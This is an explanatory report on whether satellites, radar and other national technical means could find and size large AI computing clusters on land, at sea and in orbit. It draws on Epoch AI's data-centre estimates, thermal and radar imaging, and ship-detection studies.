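# Detecting large computing facilities at sea and in orbit without on-site inspection

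## What are national technical means, and what would they have to show about a computing facility?

National technical means of verification are the satellites, radars and listening systems that a state uses to monitor another from outside its territory, usually to check whether it is complying with an arms control treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union used them during the Cold War to count each other's missiles. A state could in principle use the same instruments to look for a large cluster of AI chips, of the kind used to train and run systems such as ChatGPT, on a ship or platform at sea or across a fleet of satellites. Whether it could find the cluster and judge its size without sending anyone aboard depends on the instruments and on some simple physics of computing.

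The phrase "national technical means" goes back to the SALT I agreements of 1972. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, Washington and Moscow undertook in those agreements to verify compliance with their own assets, without on-site inspection, and not to interfere with each other's. The wording was deliberately vague because Moscow did not want to accept in writing anything that looked like an infringement of its territory. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has reproduced remarks in which Richard Helms, then director of central intelligence, said that both governments knew what the words meant and that "we'll avoid a lot of problems by saying it that way". The US military has lately been using the term less (a US Army field manual now prefers "National Reconnaissance Office overhead systems"), but writers on arms control still use it.

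The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* lists photoreconnaissance satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance (intercepting another country's transmissions) as national technical means. Thermal infrared sensors, which detect the heat that objects give off even in darkness, also fit the description, as do the radars and telescopes that states use to track and catalogue objects in orbit. A state owns these instruments and would run them for intelligence purposes even if no treaty existed. Inspection teams, staffed observation posts outside a plant and sensors at a particular site do not count, because they operate on the other party's territory and only when a treaty allows it. A meter on a data centre's power feed or a device that reports from inside its chips would not count either.

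Some writers on AI use "national technical means" more loosely. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to any method that needs little or no access from the suspected state, including whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists human sources and procurement monitoring separately. Baker's narrower usage suits the question better, because a tip-off from an employee doesn't show what a sensor can find.

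Researchers have proposed international limits on AI computing, which would do little unless someone could check compliance. Wasil and colleagues consider two kinds of violation, data centres larger than an agreement allows and training runs (the long computations that produce a model) above an agreed threshold. On land, a government can ask for building permits and grid records. Platforms on the high seas and satellites in orbit are outside every state's territory, although a ship answers to its flag state and a satellite to the state that registered it. A count limited to the parties' own territory would therefore miss both. Some companies already plan to put data centres in orbit. TechSpot (2026) reported that SpaceX has tied its merger with the AI company xAI to a plan for up to a million data-centre satellites, but judged the unveiling of the first design to be as much a pitch to investors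 as a technical roadmap.

In international waters and in orbit, staying outside the other country's territory no longer distinguishes national technical means from on-site inspection, because the facility is outside that territory too. The remaining criterion is that the observer does not board the facility, dock with it or install anything on it.

### Four tasks

Seeing a computing cluster involves four separate tasks, and a state can succeed at some and fail at others. Detection is noticing that an object exists. Identification is telling what it is, for instance a data centre rather than a warehouse. Sizing is estimating its capacity, in megawatts or in chips. Attribution is determining who owns it, who uses it and which government is responsible for it.

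Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, attempts all four on land and is open about where it falls short. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) identifies a campus in Inner Mongolia as an AI data centre and estimates its IT power, the electrical power that reaches the computing equipment, at 221 MW. The analysts could not establish whose chips were inside, and they list ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, only as the possible owner and user.

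A size estimate can go wrong earlier, when analysts identify the equipment. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was publicly known to be a data centre, but when the analysts fed its cooling equipment into their model for evaporative cooling towers, they got 1.5 GW, an implausible figure for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes the error to misidentified fans, which belonged to air-cooled condensers rather than cooling towers.

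Data centres on land also have identifying features that a ship or satellite may lack. The analysts look for external cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a factory. An observer searching for facilities at sea or in orbit would need a different checklist, and would have far fewer known examples to test it on.

Even a perfect answer on all four counts would not settle whether anyone had broken an agreement. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes collecting and interpreting data from evaluation, in which leaders decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation. It describes evaluation as an essentially political process. If a size estimate has a wide margin of error and falls close to a treaty limit, the sensor data will not settle whether the facility exceeds the limit, and leaders will have to debate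 it.

### Why a cluster cannot help leaving a trace

A chip computes by moving electric charge through its circuits, and resistance turns the energy of that movement into heat. The chip lifts no weight and stores almost nothing. A little energy leaves the building as light in optical fibres or as radio waves, too little to matter to the balance. When a cluster is running steadily, therefore,

electrical power in ≈ heat out.

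This holds for the whole facility as well as for the chips, because the pumps and fans that carry the heat away also run on electricity that ends up as heat. A site that burns fuel to generate its own electricity also gives off waste heat from its engines, and an observer would have to allow for that before comparing the electricity used with the heat released.

An observer can estimate a facility's power from either side of the balance. Turbines, substations or solar panels indicate the power supply, while chillers, cooling towers, warmed water or, on a spacecraft, radiator panels, which shed heat as infrared radiation, indicate the heat rejected. It is hard to reduce either side without reducing the computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* identifies cooling as what makes large data centres discoverable, since the chips would overheat without it.

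Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the IT power of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, from both its cooling and its generating equipment. The cooling equipment visible in June 2026 could support about 850 MW and the generating equipment about 900 MW. The company's filing for its stock-market listing pointed to at least 830 MW for the AI servers alone, or 946 MW with other computing equipment included, and Epoch AI adopted the 946 MW figure. The highest of the three figures for total IT power is about 11 per cent above the lowest. That is encouraging, but it was not a blind test, because the analysts already had the company's numbers. An undeclared cluster would have no such filing to check the estimates against.

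A count of chillers indicates a site's capacity, while a thermal reading measures its heat output at that hour. The data centres on Epoch AI's list typically consume 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A single thermal reading would therefore tend to understate the number of chips installed, and a reading during a shutdown could miss nearly all of them. Counting equipment can also fail, because buildings such as Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, even though the heat still leaves the building.

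### From megawatts to chips

Nvidia sells its GB300 chips, which SpaceXAI has installed at Colossus 2, in racks of 72. TechSpot rates one rack at 140 kW, or a little under 2 kW for each chip and its share of the processors, memory and networking around it. The company filing on Colossus 2 supports this figure, listing 110,000 GB300 chips on 220 MW, or 2 kW each. If all the power reached the racks, a 50 MW supply would feed about 350 of them, holding roughly 25,000 chips.

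In practice some of it goes elsewhere. Epoch AI reckons that a site's IT power is 1.14 times the power of its AI servers, because other computing equipment takes a share. Cooling and electrical losses come on top of that, and the analysts express them as peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE: the power capacity of the whole facility divided by its IT power. Their default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. For a facility whose total power an observer has measured, the conversion is

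number of chips = total power ÷ (peak PUE × 1.14 × server power per chip).

The same 50 MW gives quite different answers, depending on where in the chain it was measured:

| What the 50 MW refers to | Racks | GB300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the racks | 357 | 25,700 |
| IT power | 313 | 22,600 |
| Whole facility, peak PUE 1.2 | 261 | 18,800 |
| Whole facility, peak PUE 1.4 | 224 | 16,100 |

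An observer who measured 50 MW for the whole site and ignored overheads would overcount the chips by 37 to 60 per cent. The overhead depends on the cooling method (air cooling tends to need more power than evaporation), so the default figures for buildings on land may not hold for a hull in cold water or a satellite with no chillers.

The type of chip matters more. Different models draw different amounts of power, and newer ones generally do more work per watt, so analysts convert computing capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (an older model) that would match the hardware's performance. On Epoch AI's list, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has 1,037 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, has only 824 MW but the equivalent of 1,019,000. The gap is wider for Chinese hardware. Epoch AI's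 *Huawei Horinger* (2026) credits a site full of Huawei's Ascend chips with 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. Colossus 2 has nearly 1,200 per megawatt, two and a half times as many.

Analysts also usually can't see which chips a building contains. They infer the type from the owner and the opening date, using estimates of which company holds which chips and assuming a delay of about three months between sale and use. For instance, they assume that a Google building that starts up in early 2026 holds a mix of Google's own recent chips. The estimate of computing therefore depends on attribution, the task that failed in Inner Mongolia. If a cluster's owner is unknown, an observer might know its megawatts fairly well and still be unsure by a factor of two or more about the computing they support. Wasil and colleagues, who discuss converting energy use into computing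 for treaty purposes, accept that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

### How large the largest sites are

Colossus 2 is the largest operating AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, at 1,246 MW of IT power and the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100 chips. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The ranking changes quickly. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first, with Colossus 2 behind it at 946 MW. The 99 sites on the newer list add up to 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads. That list is incomplete because smaller data centres, especially those under 100 MW, are harder to find, and together they could hold a lot of computing power.

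The 50 MW cluster in the worked example would have one twenty-fifth of the IT power of Colossus 2. On land, it would fall well short of the roughly 100 MW at which the analysts normally start tracking an American site. In orbit, it would be conspicuous. SpaceX's first computing satellite, the AI1, presented in June 2026, would supply its chips with 120 kW of sustained power, somewhat less than one GB300 rack draws. A 50 MW cluster would need more than 400 of these satellites, and matching Colossus 2 would take more than 10,000.

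## How well do satellites find and measure data centres on land?

Analysts have a record of finding and measuring AI computing clusters from above only on land, and most of the public record is Epoch AI's. Its analysts buy images from commercial satellites, and a government's own reconnaissance satellites probably take sharper ones. But the analysts can also read building permits, local news and company statements, which a state looking for an undeclared cluster might not have. How far their results would apply to such a search depends on how much they relied on the images rather than these other sources.

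### Finding the site

The search for data centres usually starts with written sources. Epoch AI learns of new sites from company announcements, news stories, social media posts, other firms' databases and its own earlier list of computing clusters. The Abilene site in Texas was already on that list, and the analysts learned of a group of Amazon buildings in Mississippi from a New York Times story.

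In the Mississippi case, the analysts knew that the buildings were in Madison County but not where. They looked through free satellite pictures of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, zoomed in and found buildings that might be data centres. They confirmed this by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. The analysts did have to search the landscape, but they already knew which county to search, who owned the buildings and what that owner's buildings look like.

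Epoch AI's analysts occasionally find a data centre that nobody has mentioned to them. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Of the finds Epoch AI describes, this comes closest to discovery by image alone, but the analysts already expected a data centre in that area. When images of an area show nothing, they go back to written sources and often find an exact address in a permit.

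Once they have the location, they follow construction on images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. These images are free and frequent, but each pixel covers about ten metres, which is too coarse to show equipment. To count the fans on a cooling unit, they need images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, which they buy from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. They sometimes add video and thermal images from drones, which help establish when a site begins operating. A state relying on national technical means could not fly a drone over another country's territory.

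Permits supply much of the remaining detail. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the power of each. Operators often install enough generators to carry the whole site at its peak, so their combined power is a rough measure of the site's peak power. This method is becoming less reliable for the largest sites, some of which install far less backup than their peak load would require. Applications to run gas turbines can reveal more, because they often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

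### From cooling fans to megawatts

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, told the reporter behind 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team concentrates on cooling because it often has little direct information about power. The analysts collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features that are visible from above, namely the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. They then calculate

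IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units also remove, so their total capacity is somewhat larger than the computers' power. Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives the power of the whole facility.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model uses those numbers to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW a tower. A permit for the site puts the water flow through the towers at 144,480 gallons a minute. Engineers conventionally count three gallons a minute as one "ton" of cooling, and one ton as 4,396 watts, which gives 211.7 MW. The estimate from the image is within one per cent of the permit figure.

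According to Epoch AI, product specifications allow a data centre's true cooling capacity to be anywhere from half to twice its model's prediction, depending on how hard the operator runs the equipment. Its analysts have not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where they obtained the real cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. In other cases they could compare it only with an indirect figure, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, and its predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure.

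Those percentages overstate the model's accuracy, because the analysts adjusted it after seeing some of the reference data. Its largest error was bigger before the adjustment. A fair test would apply the finished model to sites that played no part in the adjustment, but Epoch AI does not report one. It more cautiously says that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, this means a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside the range of 71 to 140 MW.

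Cross-checking also improves the final numbers. For Abilene, the analysts had six estimates of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports and others from the cooling or the chips. The analysts judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. Without the reports, they would have had fewer figures to compare and less reason to prefer one near the bottom of the range.

### How much of the world's AI computing the analysts have found

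Epoch AI's public database opened in November 2025 with 13 large sites in the United States. Epoch AI estimated their combined capacity at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15 per cent of all the AI computing that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's directory page, *AI data centers*, gives an estimated share of 44 per cent across 86 sites in September 2026, and by 3 December Epoch AI had raised the estimate to 46 per cent. The analysts are 90 per cent confident that the true share lies between 30 and 79 per cent. The range is wide partly because the worldwide total is itself an estimate, based on chip sales.

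The 46 per cent figure does not measure the chance of detecting a given data centre. The analysts go after the largest sites first and generally leave out those that opened before 2024, so they never looked for some of the missing capacity. However, they found much of what they do cover because someone had announced it. Measuring a detection rate would require a blind search, in which analysts scan a region without any tips and compare their finds with a complete list of its data centres. Most regions have no complete public list, and no test of this kind appears to have been published.

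The evidence closest to a test fixed in advance is about opening dates. SynMax, which sells energy data drawn partly from satellite images, recorded its construction forecasts for 168 data centre projects on 8 September 2025 and later compared them with what happened. SynMax's *How accurate is our data center forecasting* claims that 99 per cent of the capacity that developers had scheduled to start earlier than SynMax thought possible did not open on time. SynMax was assessing its own product, and the list of projects came from an industry database. The result supports the idea that observers can judge progress at a known construction site more accurately than they could from the developer's schedule.

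### Two sites compared with what their owners announced

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), looks more closely at what the pictures contribute. It follows a data centre under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and examines xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, which was already running. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two projects are not fully independent. The analyst used ordinary optical images, which record reflected sunlight, and obtained most of them for free.

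Khazna, the developer in Ajman, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW facility with 20 data halls. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and the beginnings of a road. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel does not appear to have been nearly complete until around August. According to the study, the company may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna had also promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The images made this look unrealistic, and the company later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

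At Memphis, satellite images helped the FAS analyst estimate power capacity. The local utility had published an annotated satellite image that listed an existing substation at 8 MW and a planned one at 150 MW. A later image shows a third substation about as large as the planned one, so the analyst assumed it was also 150 MW. The utility's announcements give almost the same total. However, the estimate relied on the utility's figure for the planned substation, and the analyst made it after the utility had announced the expansion.

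Photographs from a plane hired for the purpose also revealed a permit breach. In 2024 xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but the photographs showed 35 by April 2025. A sharp satellite image would have worked as well. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Comparing the number of turbines with the number permitted is similar to how treaty monitors check declared weapons.

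The study concludes that optical images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic to recognise. A substation next to a data hall may serve a neighbour, water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and cloud can delay images. Even for Colossus, a known site with visible cooling equipment, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. FAS regards such figures as approximations of capacity, not measurements of use.

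### Can thermal images measure the load?

Optical images give a few hints that a site is running. A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different instant, so a spinning fan leaves coloured fringes. Epoch AI has treated these fringes as a sign of operation, along with water vapour over cooling towers and cars parked outside. These signs do not show how hard the computers are working, but a thermal image might, since the heat leaving the site equals the power going in.

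In December 2025, SatVu, a London company that sells thermal images from space, released an image of what it called a "major U.S. data centre" (SatVu, 2025). The site is a bitcoin mining company's flagship facility in Rockdale, Texas. There is only one image, although press coverage sometimes implies that there are separate images of a data centre and a mine. At a resolution of 3.5 metres, rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out by their heat, and SatVu says the pattern distinguishes the parts in use from the dormant ones.

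SatVu has a commercial interest in that reading because it sells the images to investors who want to know when a data centre starts up. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, it promises them oversight "regardless of weather", but cloud blocks thermal infrared much as it blocks visible light. The picture was also older than the release implied. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the company's first satellite took it before the camera failed, and SatVu had no working satellite in orbit when it published the release. The replacement, HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026.

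Outsiders have little to check the image against. SatVu did not disclose which mine it had photographed, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, so nobody can easily compare the image with the site's electricity records. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, attributes every interpretation of it to the company. SatVu gave no figure in megawatts and no margin of error. FAS lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research. Nobody seems to have published a power estimate made from such an image and checked against the real load.

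The physics makes that conversion difficult. A surface near 27°C radiates about 6 watts more per square metre for every degree it warms. Suppose that the whole 100,000 square metres announced for Ajman stood 5°C warmer than the surrounding ground, with all 100 MW of computing running. The extra radiation would come to roughly

6 W × 5 × 100,000 ≈ 3 MW,

or about 3 per cent of the heat produced. Most of the rest would leave in warm air and water vapour, which a satellite measuring surface temperature largely misses. To work back from 3 MW to 100 MW, an analyst would need the wind, the air temperature and the type of cooling, and any error in the small number would carry through to the large one. Resolution is a further limit. A fan 5.5 metres across covers less than two pixels of a 3.5-metre image, so analysts would still need a sharp optical picture to count the equipment.

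In 2024, Wasil and colleagues nonetheless called infrared particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because the chips give off so much heat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, as a data centre may do because its chips run constantly. Neither proposal came with a test, and to use the second a state would need images by night as well as by day and would have to rule out other buildings that run around the clock.

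One research team used coarser satellite data, NASA's measurements of land surface temperature, to compare sites before and after data centres opened, and reported an average rise of about 2°C. The blogger Andy Masley disputes that the effect is real. Even if it is, an average over many known sites would not show how much power any one of them uses.

### When only the image remains

Assessing Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is closer to what a foreign government would face than assessing the American sites. American entries such as Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* draw on regulatory filings, but the analysts had none for Horinger. They worked from seven high-resolution images, the cooling model, company disclosures and their knowledge of which chips were available. They dated the opening of three buildings by their finished exteriors and the fringes on the fans. Their estimate of the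 campus's IT power rose from 42 MW in June 2025 to 170 MW in August 2026.

Even this estimate relied partly on written sources. Epoch AI scales each building's capacity by the surrounding area's reported rack occupancy rate of about 76 per cent, which cannot be seen in images of the roofs. Construction of all three zones also began with an official ceremony, so the campus was never a secret. Huawei has not published a power figure that could be used to check the 170 MW.

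Having only satellite images would probably hamper finding data centres more than estimating their size. Analysts can count visible cooling units without permit records, and an error factor of 1.4 is a reasonable best case when the equipment is of a familiar type. The error would be larger if the analyst mistook one kind of equipment for another, as Epoch AI's did at Microsoft's Fairwater site, or if the chillers were indoors. If an agreement capped data centres at 100 MW, a site estimated at 130 MW would still have a fair chance of complying, because the 80 per cent range would extend down to 93 MW (130 divided by 1.4). The whole range would exceed the limit only if the estimate were above 140 MW.

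Finding data centres without tips is much harder. The FAS study includes an image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement. It shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, which could have been the start of many kinds of project. High-resolution commercial images start at about 15 dollars per square kilometre, so imaging Texas once would cost a private analyst around 10 million dollars, and much of the imagery would be out of date within months. A government with its own satellites does not pay by the kilometre, but it still has to choose where to point them and have people examine the images. FAS describes automatic detection of data centres as mostly conceptual for now, because it would need a great deal of training data.

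### Is it an AI data centre?

In a table of monitoring methods, Scher and Thiergart write that satellite information is "unlikely to differentiate AI vs. non-AI data centers". They add that it may struggle even to separate data centres from other industrial buildings, though they name cooling as a possible way to tell them apart. These are judgements from 2024, with no experiment behind them.

Since then the case for cooling has grown stronger. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of AI chips uses over 100 kW, against about 10 kW for a typical rack in other data centres. A 100 MW site could therefore run about 1,000 AI racks or 10,000 ordinary ones. Both would produce the same total heat, but the AI racks would take up far less space, so an AI site should have much more cooling equipment for the size of its buildings. Analysts can estimate that ratio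 from above. Epoch AI concluded that the west and south zones at Horinger had the cooling capacity of AI facilities and that the north zone did not.

That counterexample is useful but untested, because nobody outside has confirmed what the three zones contain. Bitcoin mines can also be confused with AI data centres because they pack a large electrical load into a small area. SatVu's image of the Bitcoin mine at Rockdale shows chillers, transformers and electrical yards, which an analyst would look for at an AI site. Someone who knew only that the site was hot and had a large power supply could easily have mistaken it for an AI data centre.

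Scher and Thiergart raise a further problem that better images would not solve, which is that they expect developers to become able to train one model across many separate sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips needs only about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and a site that size has modest cooling equipment and unremarkable power demand. They cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW, and that more than 80 per cent of data centre electricity went to work other than AI at the time. A state that tried to investigate every small site would spend most of its effort on ordinary ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips from the factory, with satellites in a supporting role.

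*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using satellite and aerial images, including infrared, to find hidden data centres, "especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites". Inspectors could enter a site and check whether its racks held AI chips.

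## Could a large cluster on or under the sea be found?

Analysts who search for data centres on land start from news reports, building permits and rows of cooling fans, but a cluster at sea may have none of these. A large steel object stands out against water far more clearly than a data hall does in an industrial estate, but the search is still hard because the ocean is so large and contains so many other steel objects.

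### What companies have built and planned

The largest known example lies on the seabed about 10 km off Shanghai. It has a planned capacity of 24 MW and began operating in May 2026, according to City News Service's *Waves with World's First Wind Power Undersea Data Center*. BGR's *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source* reports that it sits about 10 metres below the surface and houses some 2,000 servers. That is 12 kW of planned capacity per server, more than a whole rack uses in an ordinary data centre, so either the servers hold AI chips or much of the capacity is spare. AI chips are at least part of the explanation, since Antena 3's *China a activat primul centru de date subacvatic din lume* reports that China Telecom has installed clusters of graphics chips there. The contractor, HiCloud, has since agreed to work on a 500 MW underwater centre.

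Floating designs are less advanced. Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, has designed floating data centres of 50 MW and 200 MW. ABS (2026), an American classification society that checks ship designs against technical rules, has approved the 200 MW design in principle and is reviewing the 50 MW design in more detail. *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro* (Tom's Hardware) reported in mid-2026 that no customer had signed a contract, although OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to develop floating data centres with Samsung.

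The same article lists a 73 MW floating centre that the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines is developing with Karpowership, which operates floating power stations. Offshore Engineer's *MOL Teams Up with Kinetics for 'World's First' Floating Data Center* describes it as a retrofitted vessel, due in 2027, that could take power from one of Karpowership's vessels or from shore. In Singapore, the infrastructure company Keppel began building a four-storey floating centre in 2026 and plans to open it in 2028, according to Samoa News' *AI companies look to the ocean*. A 6.5 MW barge already operates at the port of Stockton in California.

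All of these are in port or close to a coast. The companies aiming for the open ocean work at a far smaller scale. Panthalassa, a startup in Oregon, has built Ocean-3, a steel vessel that floats upright and generates electricity from the waves for chips on board. Hindustan Times' *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around in the Pacific* describes it as 170 feet (52 metres) long and 25 feet (7.6 metres) wide, with an output of about 30 kW. That would run about 15 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The vessel has no anchor or cable, and in December 2026 it was undergoing final checks before going to sea. The next version, planned for 2027, would generate about 200 kW.

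TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) reports that the Scottish company Mocean Energy wants floating units of about 500 kW each, in clusters of up to 100 MW, but the unit it tested at sea produced about 10 kW. The developers announced all of these projects, so none of them tests whether an observer could find an unannounced facility.

### How satellites find objects on the water

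Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is the most consistent sensor for finding ships from space. It works by day or night and through cloud. A satellite sends microwave pulses down at an angle and combines the echoes it records along its orbit, which gives a sharper image than its small antenna could produce alone. Smooth water reflects most of each pulse away from the satellite and looks dark. A steel hull appears as a bright spot because its edges and corners send some of the pulse straight back.

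Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from one study in *Nature*, *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024). The researchers analysed images taken from 2017 to 2021 by two pairs of European satellites. Several of them work at Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks fishing fleets.

| Satellites | What they record | Width of strip | Resolution | Revisit time for a pair |
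|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 | Radar echoes | 250 km | about 20 m | about 6 days |
| Sentinel-2 | Reflected sunlight | 290 km | 10 m | 5 days |

The researchers' software flagged a pixel in a radar image as a possible object when

brightness > μ + n × σ,

where μ is the average brightness of the surrounding sea, σ is how much that brightness varies, and n is a threshold between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the year. They chose the thresholds so that the software would catch 60 per cent of vessels between 15 and 20 metres long. A neural network then examined each flagged spot, discarded the false ones and estimated the object's length, with a typical error of 22 metres. Waves increase σ, which is why small vessels are harder to find in rough seas.

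The researchers estimated how many ships their software missed by checking whether it had found ships that broadcast their position within two minutes of a radar image. It had found more than 95 per cent of those longer than 50 metres and about 80 per cent of those between 25 and 50 metres. Below 25 metres the rate fell steeply. The test could include only ships that were broadcasting, but the figures should also hold for silent ships of similar build, because switching off a transmitter does not change how a hull reflects radar.

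The broadcasts come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to report their identity and position to avoid collisions. International rules require it on most large ships that sail between countries. If a broadcast matches a radar detection, an observer learns the ship's name. But crews can switch the transmitter off or falsify the position, and satellites receive the signals poorly in some crowded coastal waters.

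A ship that has stopped broadcasting its position may still be using its navigation radar, and satellites flying in formation can locate it from the radar pulses. Each pulse reaches the satellites at slightly different times. If it reaches one satellite a microsecond before another, the ship is 300 metres closer to the first, which places it somewhere along a particular curve on the sea surface. A third satellite gives a second curve, and the ship is where the two cross. The method works at night and through cloud, but it cannot find a ship that is transmitting nothing.

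### Where the satellites look

Paolo and colleagues used images covering a little over 15 per cent of the ocean, which was enough for their purpose because more than three-quarters of industrial activity at sea takes place there. Most of the vessels they detected were in waters less than 200 metres deep, which make up 7 per cent of the ocean. The ocean outside the imaged area, some 300 million square kilometres, is mostly missing from the Sentinel-1 archive. Radar imaging uses so much power and produces so much data that a satellite can do it during only part of each orbit, and the European Space Agency gives priority to land and coasts. Governments keep the performance of their own ocean surveillance secret, and some can probably cover more of the open sea.

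Within the area covered, the satellites detected about 63,300 vessels at any given moment. Between 72 and 76 per cent of the industrial fishing vessels and 21 to 30 per cent of the other vessels did not appear in public tracking data. Many of the untracked transport and energy ships were in parts of Asia where satellites receive AIS poorly, so they may have been broadcasting. The satellites had also detected about 28,000 fixed structures by the end of 2021, of which 48 per cent were wind turbines and 38 per cent were oil structures in the main producing areas. An observer looking for a computing facility would have to distinguish it from these ships and structures.

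### A moored barge

A 50 MW barge moored 20 km from the coast would almost certainly be longer than 50 metres, since it has to hold about 300 racks and electrical and cooling equipment, so Sentinel-1 should detect it on nearly every pass. The software would at first treat it as a ship. Paolo and colleagues removed from their map of vessels any objects that stayed in one place, including ships at anchor for long periods, and mapped fixed structures separately.

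One study separated fixed structures from passing ships by taking the median brightness of each pixel over six months of radar images. A passing ship is bright in only one or two images and vanishes from the median, while an oil platform is bright in all of them. A new barge would therefore have to stay in place for about three months before it showed up as a structure. *Satellite data lift the veil on offshore platforms in the South China Sea* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2016) used a similar method to count 1,082 oil and gas platforms in that sea, where reliable counts had been lacking.

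Recognising the barge as a data centre is harder. A second neural network in the *Nature* study sorted fixed objects into wind, oil, other structures and noise with about 99 per cent accuracy, but only because it had tens of thousands of labelled examples. It had no category for data centres, so it would put the barge in the "other" group with piers and fish farms, or might mistake it for an oil platform.

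A commercial image with 30-centimetre pixels would show the deck clearly. It would probably not show rows of cooling fans, because Samsung Heavy's design uses seawater for cooling, so there would be little to count using Epoch AI's method for sites on land. If the barge generated its own electricity, it would resemble one of Karpowership's floating power stations, and the best clue might be that it had no power line to shore and no oil or gas field to serve. If it took its power from shore through a cable, as Samsung Heavy's design also allows, there would be no power plant to notice. Fuel deliveries and warm water could also help identify the barge and estimate its size.

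Some computing facilities would share a structure that has another use. ITPro's *Panthalassa has opened the ocean frontier* reports that Aikido Technologies plans to put a data centre inside a floating wind platform, beginning with 100 kW in the North Sea. Classification software would correctly label the platform a wind turbine without detecting the data centre.

Automatic searches could miss a barge inside a harbour. Paolo and colleagues classified nothing within 1 km of the shore, because rocks and uncertain coastlines cause false detections there. A state looking for floating data centres could image the major ports directly, and probably already does so for other reasons.

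### A converted ship that moves

A cargo ship with servers in its hold would be as easy to detect as any other large ship whenever a radar satellite passed over it. Between passes it could go a long way. At 10 knots, it would cover

18.5 km/h × 144 hours ≈ 2,700 km

in the six days between Sentinel-1 images. The circle that it could have reached has an area of about 22 million square kilometres, more than twice the size of Europe. Much of that circle might be open ocean, where Sentinel-1 takes few images. An observer who lost the ship would probably do better to wait for it near ports and straits, or to listen for its radar, than to search the whole circle.

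If the ship kept broadcasting, following it would be easy. The broadcast would not reveal the ship's purpose, because the crew enters the ship type and might still list a former cargo ship as a cargo ship. Its movements might look strange, for instance if it stayed at sea for months without calling at a cargo terminal. Idle tankers and storage ships also wait at sea for long periods, so this would only be a reason to look more closely.

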